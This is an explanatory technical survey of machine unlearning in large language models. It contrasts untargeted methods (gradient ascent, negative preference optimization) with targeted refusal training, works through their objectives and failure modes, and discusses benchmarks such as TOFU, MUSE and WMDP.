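# Untargeted and Targeted Unlearning in Large Language Models

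## What unlearning asks of a language model, and two ways to ask it

Machine unlearning changes a trained model so that its output no longer reflects chosen training data or a chosen body of knowledge, without the expense of training a new model. Large language models learn from enormous text collections to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). The material to remove from them can be one person's biography, the text of a novel or the dangerous parts of virology. Some methods only train the model away from its old answers, while others also train it to give a replacement answer, nearly always some version of "I don't know".

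### Where the demand comes from, and why developers do not simply retrain

Privacy law is one reason for unlearning. Article 17 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people demand the erasure of their personal data, and *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) counts it among the legal pressures behind the field. The person most likely to use this right is a private individual rather than a public figure. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) describes one who is mentioned in a single Wikipedia article, but about whom a model can still answer questions. Copyright is another reason. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the use of its articles in training.

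With hazardous knowledge, the developer wants the removal, and no data owner has asked for it. The usual safeguard is to train the model to refuse harmful requests, but the knowledge stays in the model, and users can bypass the refusals with prompts called jailbreaks. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, argue that an unlearned model would be safer even when jailbroken, because it would have no hazardous knowledge to reveal. This argument holds only if unlearning actually removes the knowledge.

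The clean solution would be to delete the offending data and train again. For a frontier-scale model this is often prohibitively expensive, as Yoon, Jun and No (2026) concede in *Position*, even though they defend retraining as the right standard. Sometimes the original pipeline or the records of where the data came from are missing. Requests also keep arriving. In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) give the example of Alice, who asks for erasure under the GDPR, and Bob, who asks 31 days later. The developer has 30 days to meet each request, so it cannot wait and handle both in one retraining run. Retraining without a person's data also requires finding every passage about that person in a web-scale corpus, which Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, regard as a more serious obstacle than the cost of computing.

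### The sets and the common objective

Suppose a model has learned twenty questions and answers about an invented novelist, Maren Oduya. One question is "What did Maren Oduya's mother do for a living?", and the answer is "Her mother was a lighthouse keeper." Oduya asks the developer to remove her from the model.

The twenty pairs about her are the forget set, $D_F$, the examples whose influence the model is meant to lose. The retain set, $D_R$, is everything on which the model should stay as it was. The neighbour set is the part of the retain set that closely resembles the forget set, such as the questions about Tobias Renck, another invented novelist in the same data. Damage tends to show first in the neighbour set. When Maini and colleagues unlearned 5% of their fictitious authors with an early method, performance fell sharply on the remaining fictitious authors and less on real authors,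 while answers about general world facts hardly changed. The retrained model is the one the developer would have had by training from the start without the forget set.

Most methods that alter the model's weights (its trained parameters, written $\theta$) minimise a sum of two terms:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\big[\ell_f(x,y;\theta)\big] \;+\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_R}\big[\ell_r(x,y;\theta)\big]$$

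Here $x$ is a question and $y$ its answer. The forget loss $\ell_f$ is small when the model has changed as desired on questions about Oduya, and the retain loss $\ell_r$ is small when the model still behaves as it should on everything else. The weight $\lambda$ sets how much the retain loss counts relative to the forget loss. At $\lambda = 0$, the objective does nothing to preserve the model's answers about Renck or the capital of France.

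Techniques differ mainly in the forget loss. For the retain loss there are two standard choices. One is ordinary cross-entropy, the loss that trained the model in the first place, which researchers label GD for gradient descent:

$$\ell_r^{\text{GD}} = -\log p(y\mid x;\theta)$$

It rewards the model for giving high probability to the recorded answer about Renck. The other is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It compares the model's next-token predictions with those of the original model, whose weights are $\theta_{\text{ref}}$:

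$$\ell_r^{\text{KL}} = \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x;\theta)\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid x;\theta_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

Cross-entropy requires a correct answer to train on, while KL requires only the original model and preserves its predictions across the whole vocabulary, including its mistakes. The order of the two distributions also matters. Yuan and colleagues put the unlearned model first, as above, which penalizes it most for putting probability on tokens to which the original model gave low probability. Maini and colleagues put the original model first, which penalizes the unlearned model most for lowering the probability of tokens that the original model rated likely. Both versions are called "KL", so two results with that label may come from different training objectives.

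The abbreviation "GD" can also be misread. *Distinguishable Deletion* (Yang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses it for gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with the cross-entropy retain term.

### Untargeted and targeted

Yuan and colleagues call an unlearning method targeted if its training specifies what the model should output on the forget set, and untargeted if it does not. The specified output is usually a refusal.

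Suppose the developer uses gradient ascent, the simplest untargeted method, which runs training backwards to raise the prediction loss on Oduya's twenty answers. The probability of "lighthouse keeper" drops, but the forget loss doesn't determine which other words become more likely. The model might now answer "Her mother was a schoolteacher" or "Her mother was was was was". Published samples show similar outputs. Yuan and colleagues report that after negative preference optimization (a gentler relative of gradient ascent), a model gave the name of a fictitious author from Kuwait City as Fatima Al-Sabah instead of Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti. Maini and colleagues show another model that began a fluent sentence about an author's career and then repeated the word "running".

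Under targeted unlearning, the developer keeps the question about Oduya's mother but replaces the answer. In the simplest version, which Maini and colleagues introduced, the developer picks the new answer at random from a list of a hundred phrasings of "I do not know the answer" and trains the model on these pairs in the ordinary way. A user who asks the question then gets a readable refusal. However, the model may also start refusing the question about Renck's mother, which looks almost the same.

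"Untargeted" is a slightly misleading word, because some of these methods do have a precise target. Maximum entropy trains every next-token prediction on the forget set towards the uniform distribution, in which each of the $K$ tokens in the vocabulary has probability $1/K$. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) drives the model's hidden states, the vectors it computes between input and output, towards a random vector multiplied by a constant. Both still count as untargeted because the term refers only to the text that a user will read after asking about Oduya's mother, which neither method specifies.

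### Three goals that people confuse

What would count as success with Oduya? Researchers give at least three answers, often under the same word.

The classical answer is that the model should behave like the retrained model. Yoon and colleagues state it formally. Training involves chance, so the retrained model is really a distribution over possible models, $\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)$, and unlearning succeeds approximately if the distribution of unlearned models, $\mathcal{L}(\Theta')$, lies within some tolerance $\tau$ of it:

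$$\mathrm{Dist}\big(\mathcal{L}(\Theta'),\,\mathcal{L}(\Theta_R)\big)\le\tau$$

A more modest goal is non-disclosure, which requires only that the model not reveal the content. The remaining goal is for the model to acknowledge that it lacks the knowledge. *Unlearners Can Lie* (Gu, Du and colleagues, 2026) includes this in its definition of honest unlearning, which requires that the knowledge be gone and that the model acknowledge this, even when a user rephrases the question or asks a mild follow-up.

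Here is how four possible answers to the question about Oduya's mother fare.

| Answer | Like the retrained model? | Non-disclosure? | Admits ignorance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "A lighthouse keeper." | Only if the fact survives elsewhere in the data | No | No |
| "A schoolteacher." | Quite possibly | Yes | No |
| "Was was was was." | No | Yes | No |
| "I don't know." | Often not | Yes | Yes, if it holds up when the user asks again |

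One answer cannot establish that an unlearned model matches the retrained model, since that goal concerns whole distributions, but an answer can be more or less typical of the retrained model. The made-up schoolteacher is typical because a model trained on no data about Oduya tends to guess. Yoon and colleagues object to counting refusals as unlearning for the same reason, because a blanket refusal hides the fact completely but still differs from what the retrained model would do. The first row is the reverse case, where an answer reveals the fact but can still match what the retrained model would say. If a newspaper profile in the permitted data also mentions the lighthouse, the retrained model will answer correctly, and a correctly unlearned model should too.

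The gibberish row also has a privacy problem. Lee and colleagues point out that a model can over-unlearn, so that its loss is larger on the forgotten text than on text it has never seen. An outsider who measures the loss can then infer that the text was in the training data. A patient whose records trained a diagnostic model may want to hide exactly that fact.

The last row is also less safe than it looks. In tests by Gu and colleagues, a model trained to refuse did so often, but it kept picking correct answers to multiple-choice questions about the same subject. It met the goal of non-disclosure in conversation but only appeared ignorant.

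Yoon and colleagues want to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for matching the retrained model and to call everything else suppression, editing or alignment. Part of their argument is that a model can keep abilities that it gained from the forgotten examples but that go beyond them. For example, a developer might have trained a model on another company's mathematical reasoning traces without permission and now have to unlearn them. A model that declines those particular problems satisfies non-disclosure, but it keeps any general improvement in mathematics that it gained from the traces.

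Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, doubt that unlearning should aim to imitate the retrained model, because nobody can predict how that model will answer and what it says may be false. Oduya asked for erasure, and she might get a model that falsely tells strangers her mother was a schoolteacher. If they believe it, she can correct them only by publishing the truth. Yoon and colleagues reply that removing data was never meant to guarantee accuracy, and that someone who wants a refusal is asking for a policy about answers. That seems right by definition, but it doesn't help Oduya much. The disagreement is more about what the developer has promised than about technique, and that promise can reasonably vary. Ren and colleagues suggest that data-protection law may require actual removal, while a filter for harmful knowledge may need only to control the output.

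### Other ways of sorting the methods

Researchers have not settled on one classification of unlearning methods. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, sort twelve methods into three families. Divergence-driven optimization pushes the model's predictions away from the original ones, representation misalignment disturbs the hidden states, and rejection-based unlearning trains refusals. They call only the rejection-based family targeted. Gu and colleagues also use three groups but divide the methods differently, putting maximum entropy together with RMU as methods that randomise what the model computes about the forget set. Yoon and colleagues sort methods by intent and also group these two together.

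| Technique | Yuan and colleagues | Fan and colleagues | Gu and colleagues | Yoon and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Untargeted | Divergence-driven | Gradient-ascent based | Likelihood suppression |
| Negative preference optimization | Untargeted | Divergence-driven | Gradient-ascent based | Likelihood suppression |
| Maximum entropy | Untargeted | Not among the twelve | Feature-randomizing | Obfuscation |
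| RMU | Not among their methods | Representation misalignment | Feature-randomizing | Obfuscation |
| Refusal training | Targeted | Rejection-based, targeted | Rejection-based | Behavioural refusal |

Maximum entropy is hard to classify. Like gradient ascent, it acts on output probabilities, but it moves the model toward a specified target, while gradient ascent only moves it away from the text to be forgotten. RMU also has a target but acts on the model's internal activations. In *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Tan and colleagues (2025) avoid this difficulty by grouping methods according to whether the loss compares the model with a piece of text, a probability distribution or a set of internal activations. Maximum entropy then falls under distributions, with the uniform distribution as its reference.

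Ren and colleagues classify unlearning methods by whether they are intended to remove knowledge or suppress it. They put gradient ascent and negative preference optimization in the removal category and RMU in the suppression category with refusal training, so untargeted methods fall into both. They also discuss evidence that methods intended to remove knowledge often work like suppression. *Unlearning in LLMs* (2026) classifies methods by where they intervene (the data, the architecture, the parameters or some mixture) rather than by the answer or the intention.

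Yang and colleagues divide unlearning methods into knowledge deletion and what they call distinguishable refusal. This split is the closest to the one between untargeted and targeted unlearning, but the two differ. Their refusal methods typically leave the weights unchanged and use a special prompt or a separate detector to catch sensitive questions when the model is used. Training a model to refuse changes its weights, and they classify direct preference optimization (DPO), which can train a model to prefer refusals to the old answers, as deletion. Criticisms of "refusal" in their sense, such as that the model's knowledge stays fully intact, therefore don't automatically apply to targeted unlearning.

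### Benchmarks and scores

Oduya would fit well into TOFU, the Task of Fictitious Unlearning by Maini and colleagues. They had GPT-4 invent 200 authors with 20 question-answer pairs each, then fine-tuned models (trained them a little further) on all 4,000 pairs. The task is to forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (2, 10 or 20 people). Because the authors are invented, the original training data contains nothing about them. Fine-tuning the same base model again on only the remaining authors therefore provides a stand-in for the retrained model and takes little compute. *Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the de facto testbed for language models.

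ROUGE, its most familiar score, measures the word overlap between an answer and a reference. TOFU uses ROUGE-L recall, which finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the reference. The reference "Her mother was a lighthouse keeper" has six words. The false answer "Her mother was a schoolteacher" matches four of them and scores 0.67, while the true answer "A lighthouse keeper" matches three and scores 0.5. "I don't know" matches none and scores zero.

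ROUGE on the forget set is therefore a poor measure of whether the fact leaked, and a lower value is not always better. Yuan and colleagues measured an average of about 0.41 on the forget set for TOFU's stand-in for the retrained model, which reaches that score by guessing in the right format. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reports that older methods score far below the retrained model and interprets this as a sign of mostly nonsensical output.

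Model utility measures how well the model still performs on material it was not meant to forget. Maini and colleagues take three scores (ROUGE, the probability of the correct answer, and a truth ratio) on three sets of questions (retained authors, real authors, and world facts) and compute the harmonic mean of the nine numbers. One very low score sharply reduces a harmonic mean. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08. Yuan and colleagues keep the name but add three more scores, for repetitive tokens, drift in meaning, and factual agreement with the reference, so model utility values from the two papers are not comparable.

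The truth ratio also underlies forget quality, the score that ties TOFU to the retrained model. For a question $q$, take five wrong answers $\hat a$ and a paraphrase $\tilde a$ of the right one, and compare their probabilities after adjusting for length:

$$R_{\text{truth}}=\frac{\frac{1}{5}\sum_{\hat a}P(\hat a\mid q)^{1/|\hat a|}}{P(\tilde a\mid q)^{1/|\tilde a|}}$$

A model that learned about the lighthouse gives the paraphrase a higher probability than the wrong answers, so the ratio is low. If the model has not learned about it, right and wrong answers get about equal probability and the ratio is near one. Computing the ratio for every forget-set question gives one distribution for the unlearned model and one for the retrained model. A Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions and returns a p-value, which is the forget quality. The test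 can distinguish the two models when this value is near zero but not when it is near one.

On the 1% task, none of the four methods in the original paper reached 0.05. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* reported 0.99 a few months later. That is a large improvement, but failing to detect a difference doesn't show that there is none, and the test uses only 40 questions on this task. The score also doesn't measure whether the model's sentences are readable. Yoon and colleagues add that several later studies, including one by Yuan and colleagues, use TOFU's data but drop the comparison with the retrained model and count a failure to reproduce the answer as forgetting.

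MUSE, the benchmark by Lee and colleagues, uses real text from BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. It has six criteria. Three cover what the data owner wants: no verbatim copying, no answers about the content and no trace that the text was in the training data. The other three cover what the company running the model wants: preserved general abilities, and unlearning that works for large removals and for successive requests. The check for traces compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, while the checks for copying and answering use ROUGE and treat a lower score as better.

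WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy by Li and colleagues, tests hazardous knowledge with four-choice questions on biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry. The questions cover precursors, neighbours and components of the dangerous material, to avoid publishing the material itself. Developers typically unlearn on a collection of relevant papers and documents, and use general text as a retain set to preserve the model's general abilities. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), for instance, uses Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Unlearning succeeds if accuracy falls close to 25%, the rate of random guessing, with little loss on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Fan and colleagues prefer WMDP to TOFU and MUSE because those benchmarks first fine-tune the model on the material it will later forget, which already harms its general abilities. However, WMDP has no exact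 list of training examples to delete and supplies no retrained model, so it can't provide a measure like forget quality. Nor can a score of 25% establish whether the model would respond to a direct question by refusing, making up an answer or producing meaningless text.

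## Untargeted unlearning by gradient ascent

Gradient ascent (GA) reverses the sign of the ordinary training step, so the model gets worse at predicting the text to be forgotten. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) credit its use on language models to Jang and colleagues (2022) and Yao and colleagues (2023). Even then, it was rarely used alone. Yao's group added one loss that trained the model to give replacement answers and another that kept its predictions on retained data close to the original ones. They also noticed that models unlearned by ascent tended to repeat words.

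### One step of ascent

Take the question about Maren Oduya's mother and its recorded answer. At each position in the answer, the model assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. The loss on the answer adds up the negative logarithms of these probabilities:

$$-\log p(y\mid x;\theta) = -\sum_t \log p(y_t\mid x, y_{<t};\theta)$$

The gradient of this loss gives the direction in which to change the weights so that the loss rises fastest. Training steps against that direction, while gradient ascent steps along it, with a learning rate $\eta$ that sets the size of the step:

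$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in D_F}\big[-\log p(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

In the common objective, this means using the forget loss $\ell_f = \log p(y\mid x;\theta)$ and, for pure gradient ascent, setting $\lambda = 0$.

The sum covers every token of "Her mother was a lighthouse keeper", including the first four words. "Her mother was a" would still be a likely opening for a model that had never learned about Oduya. Gradient ascent lowers the probability of those words as well as "lighthouse keeper", so it damages the model's grammar, which the developer did not ask to remove.

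### Why ascent does not rewind training

The usual justification for gradient ascent is that training lowered the loss on the examples to be forgotten, so raising it again should approximately undo their influence. An exact reversal would need the gradients from the original training steps. Gradient ascent instead computes new gradients, starting from the finished model's weights, which differ from the weights at those steps and also reflect any later training.

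*On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (Yu, He et al., 2025) tested how the order of training affects gradient ascent. The researchers fine-tuned several Llama and Qwen models on the same four datasets, placing one of them, a set of safe refusals, first, second, third or last. They then ran gradient ascent on the refusals. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, one epoch (one pass through the data) lowered the average log-probability of refusals by 14.9 when they had come first in training, but by only 2.9 when they had come last. All five models in the paper's table forgot the refusals least when they had come last. If gradient ascent reversed training, the most recently learned data should have been the easiest to unlearn.

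Yu and colleagues also prove a version of this for linear regression. Two models trained on the same data in different orders start ascent with slightly different weights. In the directions that affect predictions on the forget set, each step multiplies that difference by a factor greater than one, so the models' predictions diverge exponentially and cannot both match those of the single retrained model. The proof covers gradient ascent on the forget set alone, not methods that also train on retained data.

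### A push that does not fade

A language model computes a score, called a logit, for each token $v$ in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. If $z_y$ is the logit of the correct token, then

$$p_y = \frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}, \qquad -\log p_y = -z_y + \log\sum_v e^{z_v}$$

Differentiating the loss gives

$$\frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_y} = -(1-p_y), \qquad \frac{\partial(-\log p_y)}{\partial z_v} = p_v \quad (v\neq y)$$

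Ascent therefore pushes the correct logit down with strength $1-p_y$. This push grows as the model forgets the correct token, from 0.1 when the token's probability is 0.9 to 0.99 when it is 0.01. Ordinary training uses the same gradient in the opposite direction and is self-limiting, because the push shrinks towards zero as the model learns the answer.

The cross-entropy loss has no upper limit. It is about 0.1 when the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.9, 4.6 at 0.01 and 13.8 at one in a million, and it keeps growing as the probability approaches zero. Gu and colleagues point out that the model can always raise the loss further by lowering the correct token's logit or raising the others.

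The second derivative above shows that gradient ascent raises each wrong token's logit in proportion to that token's probability, so the likeliest wrong token gains most. Suppose the vocabulary has only three words, with probabilities of 0.01 for the unwanted token "lighthouse", 0.79 for "schoolteacher" and 0.20 for "was". One step of size 1, applied directly to the logits, raises "schoolteacher" to about 0.88 and cuts "was" to about 0.12. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls this the squeezing effect and shows that it gets stronger as the unwanted token becomes less likely. The effect may help explain why these models get stuck on one word, though a real model's behaviour is harder to predict because it shares its weights across all positions.

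### Catastrophic collapse

Zhang and colleagues ran gradient ascent on TOFU with Llama-2-7B-chat for ten epochs and called the result catastrophic collapse. Model utility fell quickly to zero. Forget quality rose briefly and then fell too. It peaked at the sixth gradient step on the task of forgetting 1% of the authors. On the 5% and 10% tasks, it peaked below 0.05 and then shrank to a tiny value. The models eventually produced gibberish.

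Forget quality falls even as the model forgets more, because the score measures resemblance to a model that never saw the authors. Such a model still gives ordinary probabilities to ordinary sentences, but gradient ascent keeps lowering the unlearned model's probabilities below that level.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to gradients that do not shrink after an example is forgotten. For a simple softmax classifier, they show that the gradient on a forgotten example has a roughly constant size, so each further step can change the output by about as much as the last. They also prove that gradient ascent diverges at a linear rate in a logistic model, and they use this result to motivate negative preference optimization.

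### Why early stopping is unreliable

Forget quality peaks before it collapses, but stopping at the peak is difficult. Zhang and colleagues found that the right time to stop varied across tasks with no clear pattern. Locating the peak also requires the retrained model, and a developer who had that model would not need to unlearn.

The useful interval can also be short. *Auditing Reasoning-Trace Memorization Claims after Unlearning with Head-Conditioned Canaries* (2026) planted secrets, known as canaries, in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and applied four amounts of gradient ascent. After the smallest amount, the model still revealed the secrets at a rate of about 0.87. The next amount was four times as large, and after it the model scored zero on all 360 probes, including the question-answering ones, so any usable stopping point must have been between the two.

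*Ascent Fails to Forget* (Mavrothalassitis, Puigdemont et al., 2025) examined the problem in image classifiers, where it was feasible to retrain 100 models for comparison. Most ascent runs either changed almost nothing or broke the classifier. A few seemed to make the classifier forget ten randomly chosen images, but only with the right learning rate and stopping time, and choosing these after seeing the results makes the method look better than it is. Different examples also appear to be unlearned at different speeds, so one stopping time may be too early for some and too late for others.

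Their theoretical argument is more damaging because it doesn't depend on when ascent stops. If the forget set is a random sample of the training data, a retrained model should do about as well on it as on any unseen data. A good classifier does quite well on unseen data, so making it fail on the forget set moves it away from the retrained model. In a logistic regression with correlated data, they found that for forget sets of certain sizes, ascent combined with descent on the retained data moved the model away from the retrained one from the start, so leaving it unchanged would have been better than stopping at any point. These results come from classifiers rather than language models, but Oduya's biography has a similar overlap with the rest of the data, since it shares sentence patterns with Renck's.

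### Adding a retain loss

The standard repair is gradient difference, also written GradDiff or GA+GD, which adds cross-entropy on the retain set:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\big[\log p(y\mid x;\theta)\big] \;-\; \lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{D_R}\big[\log p(y\mid x;\theta)\big]$$

If a step damages the answers about Renck, the retain gradient on them grows and counteracts the damage. This protects the material that the retain set covers. But the retain loss cannot go below zero, while the forget term can fall without limit, so the sum still has no minimum if the model can keep making the forgotten answers less likely with little damage to the rest.

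In the TOFU runs by Zhang and colleagues, gradient ascent with this retain loss peaked at the sixth step on the 1% task and then declined sharply, as did gradient ascent alone. A KL retain term did not solve the problem either. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used one with gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, and model utility fell from 0.63 before unlearning to 0.54 on the 1% task and to zero on the 5% and 10% tasks.

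A model can remain usable after GradDiff makes larger removals in some settings. *Crossing the Margin Cliff* (Yin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports a utility of 0.47 after GradDiff removed 10% of the TOFU authors from a 1-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, compared with about 0.6 for several methods that forgot less. In the 8-billion-parameter model, general utility collapsed under GradDiff. Of the 42 combinations of method and model size tested, that run was the only one to push the forgotten answers below the level of the retrained model, measured by the margin between the correct token and its strongest rival. Yin and colleagues attribute the low margin to destruction of the model rather than well-judged forgetting.

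Even a stable GradDiff run aims at the wrong place if the goal is to match the retrained model. Zhao, Mohammadi Amiri and Magdon-Ismail (2026), in *Loss is Not Behavior*, write the objective as the retain loss minus $\rho$ times the forget loss. At $\rho = 0$ only the retain loss is left, and minimizing it fully is retraining. Any positive $\rho$ moves the solution away. In linear regression with a single forgotten example, their formula for the overshoot on that example reduces to

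$$\text{overshoot} = \frac{\rho k}{1-\rho k}\; e$$

where $e$ is the retrained model's own error on the example and $k$ measures how distinctive the example is, given the retained data. With $\rho k = 0.1$, the overshoot is about a tenth of $e$. At 0.5 it equals $e$, at 0.9 it is nine times $e$, and at 1 the objective no longer has a minimum. An unusual example is therefore the easiest to overshoot. A separate quantity in the full formula determines how much of the change spills over into retained outputs.

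Matching the retrained model's forget loss would not remove the difference. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks on handwritten digits, then used several gradient-based methods to unlearn one class, matching each network's forget loss to the retrained model's. The networks still differed widely in their predictions on the forgotten class.

### Measuring the damage with the G-effect

Wang and colleagues wanted to see when and where an unlearning objective harms the rest of the model, so they introduced the gradient effect, or G-effect. Let $\mathcal{L}_u$ be the unlearning objective and $\mathcal{R}$ the ordinary prediction loss on some data $D$. After one small step that lowers $\mathcal{L}_u$, the change in $\mathcal{R}$ is approximately

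$$\mathcal{R}(D;\theta_{\text{new}})-\mathcal{R}(D;\theta)\approx -\eta\;\underbrace{\nabla_\theta\mathcal{R}(D;\theta)^{\top}\,\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_u(D_F;\theta)}_{\text{G-effect}}$$

A negative G-effect means the step worsens predictions on $D$. A developer wants a strongly negative value on the forget set and a value of zero or more on everything else.

For gradient ascent, $\mathcal{L}_u$ is the negative of the prediction loss on the forget set. Its G-effect on that set is minus the squared length of a gradient, so it is never positive. On retained data, the G-effect is negative whenever the two sets' gradients point in broadly similar directions, meaning that learning about Oduya would also have helped the model with Renck. This is one reason for damage to appear early in the neighbour set.

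Wang and colleagues tracked both values over about 60 steps on the 5% TOFU task with Llama-2-7B. The forget-set value fell to about $-3.5\times10^5$, and the retained-data value followed a curve of similar size and shape. Most of the harm came between steps 20 and 40. Before step 20, the gain in forgetting could exceed the damage, which fits the brief peak that Zhang and colleagues saw. Both values later returned towards zero because further steps did little additional harm, but the earlier harm remained, since the effects accumulate. The shallow layers, nearest the input, were damaged more than the middle and deep layers. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that ascent distorts general knowledge.

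They attribute the enormous G-effects to a factor in the gradient. The derivative of $\log p$ is $\frac{1}{p}\nabla_\theta p$, and the $1/p$, which they call inverse confidence, passed $10^{17}$ at around step 30. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the token's own logit still never exceeds 1, because the derivative of $p$ with respect to that logit is $p(1-p)$, whose factor of $p$ cancels the $1/p$. Inverse confidence alone therefore can't account for the size of the G-effects, and how strongly the weights affect the logits must also matter. The G-effect is a small-step approximation, so its exact values are less reliable than the timing and the contrast between layers.

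The diagnosis still led to a useful fix, weighted gradient ascent, which multiplies each token's term by $p^\alpha$ and treats this weight as fixed when computing the gradient. With $\alpha = 1$, the size of the gradient on the token's logit becomes $p(1-p)$, which is 0.09 at a probability of 0.9 and about 0.01 at a probability of 0.01. On the 5% task, ordinary ascent with a KL term left Llama-2-7B with no utility, while the weighted version with the same term kept a utility of 0.64. However, its forget quality was still far below 0.05.

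### Gradient ascent in recent work

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly use plain gradient ascent as a baseline or build other methods from it. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) tests it alongside other methods on a new benchmark. It was a poor baseline in the canary study because the unlearned model scored zero on every probe, so its results could not show whether a secret survives in a model's reasoning after disappearing from its answers.

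Other papers try to control the ascent update. *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning* (2025) redirects it by mixing in losses on safe answers. *RepSelect* (2026) weakens the dominant directions in the gradient before updating the model. After an attack designed to recover forgotten answers, all but one of its variants kept those answers less probable than unfiltered ascent did. *Is Gradient Ascent Really Necessary?* (2026) proposes replacing ascent with a method called MOX.

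Losses that stop pushing down a token's probability once it is low are stable, but Yin and colleagues argue that they can leave the old answer easy to recover through later fine-tuning. Gradient ascent keeps pushing, which is a reason for continued interest in it, but in their tests it wrecked the model within tens of steps. Their own method sets the strength of the push by how far the correct token's lead over its strongest rival exceeds the same lead in a reference model. The push therefore continues after the token becomes improbable and weakens once the lead falls below the reference level.

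## Untargeted unlearning by negative preference optimization

Negative preference optimization (NPO) updates the model in the same direction as gradient ascent, but the updates for an answer shrink as the model forgets it. Zhang and colleagues proposed NPO in 2024 to address catastrophic collapse, deriving its loss from a technique for training chatbots on people's preferences between answers. It has since become a standard baseline.

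### From preferred answers to unwanted ones

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues published in 2023, trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt $x$. Someone has compared the two answers and chosen a winner, $y_w$, over a loser, $y_l$. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x;\theta)}{p(y_w\mid x;\theta_{\text{ref}})}-\beta\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x;\theta)}{p(y_l\mid x;\theta_{\text{ref}})}\right)\right]$$

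As before, $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ are the original model's weights. The sigmoid function $\sigma(t)=1/(1+e^{-t})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each fraction is an answer's current probability divided by its original probability, so the loss falls when the winner becomes more likely or the loser less likely. At the start of training, both fractions equal 1 and the sigmoid equals 1/2. Once the winner's fraction is much larger than the loser's, the sigmoid is close to 1 and widening the gap further barely lowers the loss. With a larger $\beta$, this happens at a smaller gap.

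An unlearning request supplies only half of each pair. The developer knows that "Her mother was a lighthouse keeper" is unwanted, but the request comes with no better answer. Zhang and colleagues therefore treat the forget-set answer as the loser and delete the winner's term. Writing $p$ for the answer's current probability, $p_{\text{ref}}$ for its original probability and $r = p/p_{\text{ref}}$ for the ratio, the forget loss on one example becomes

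$$\ell_f^{\text{NPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log\sigma(-\beta\log r) = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)$$

The two forms are equal because $-\log\sigma(-t)=\log(1+e^t)$.

NPO is untargeted because it drops the preferred response from the DPO loss, leaving nothing in the loss to favour a replacement answer. *Distribution Preference Optimization* (2025) describes this as a weakness. Using a refusal as the preferred response gives a targeted method, DPO with refusals.

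### Why the loss has a floor

Since $r^\beta$ is always positive, the logarithm is positive and the NPO loss cannot fall below zero. With $\beta = 0.1$, the loss on an answer is 13.9 before unlearning, 9.8 when the ratio $r$ has dropped to 0.01, and 1.9 at $10^{-10}$. By contrast, gradient ascent minimizes $\log p$, which has no lower limit.

The NPO loss approaches zero without ever reaching it. Making a forgotten answer even less likely always lowers the loss slightly, so a model trained with NPO alone keeps diverging, though more and more slowly. Zhang and colleagues suspect that any method that tries to reverse training will diverge to some extent.

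When $\beta$ is very small, NPO turns into gradient ascent. In that case $r^\beta \approx 1+\beta\log r$, and so

$$\frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\;\approx\;\frac{2}{\beta}\log 2+\log p-\log p_{\text{ref}}$$

Only $\log p$ depends on the weights being trained, and it is exactly the gradient ascent loss. The other two terms are constants, so they do not affect the gradient.

### The adaptive weight

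Differentiating the NPO loss gives the gradient of gradient ascent multiplied by a weight:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\ell_f^{\text{NPO}} = W\,\nabla_\theta\log p, \qquad W=\frac{2p^{\beta}}{p^{\beta}+p_{\text{ref}}^{\beta}}$$

At the start, $p = p_{\text{ref}}$ and the weight is 1, so the first step of NPO is a gradient ascent step. After that, the weight depends on $\beta$ and on how far the answer's probability has fallen.

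| Ratio $p/p_{\text{ref}}$ | Weight at $\beta=0.1$ | Weight at $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.89 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.77 | 0.02 |
| $10^{-6}$ | 0.40 | 0.000002 |
| $10^{-20}$ | 0.02 | practically 0 |

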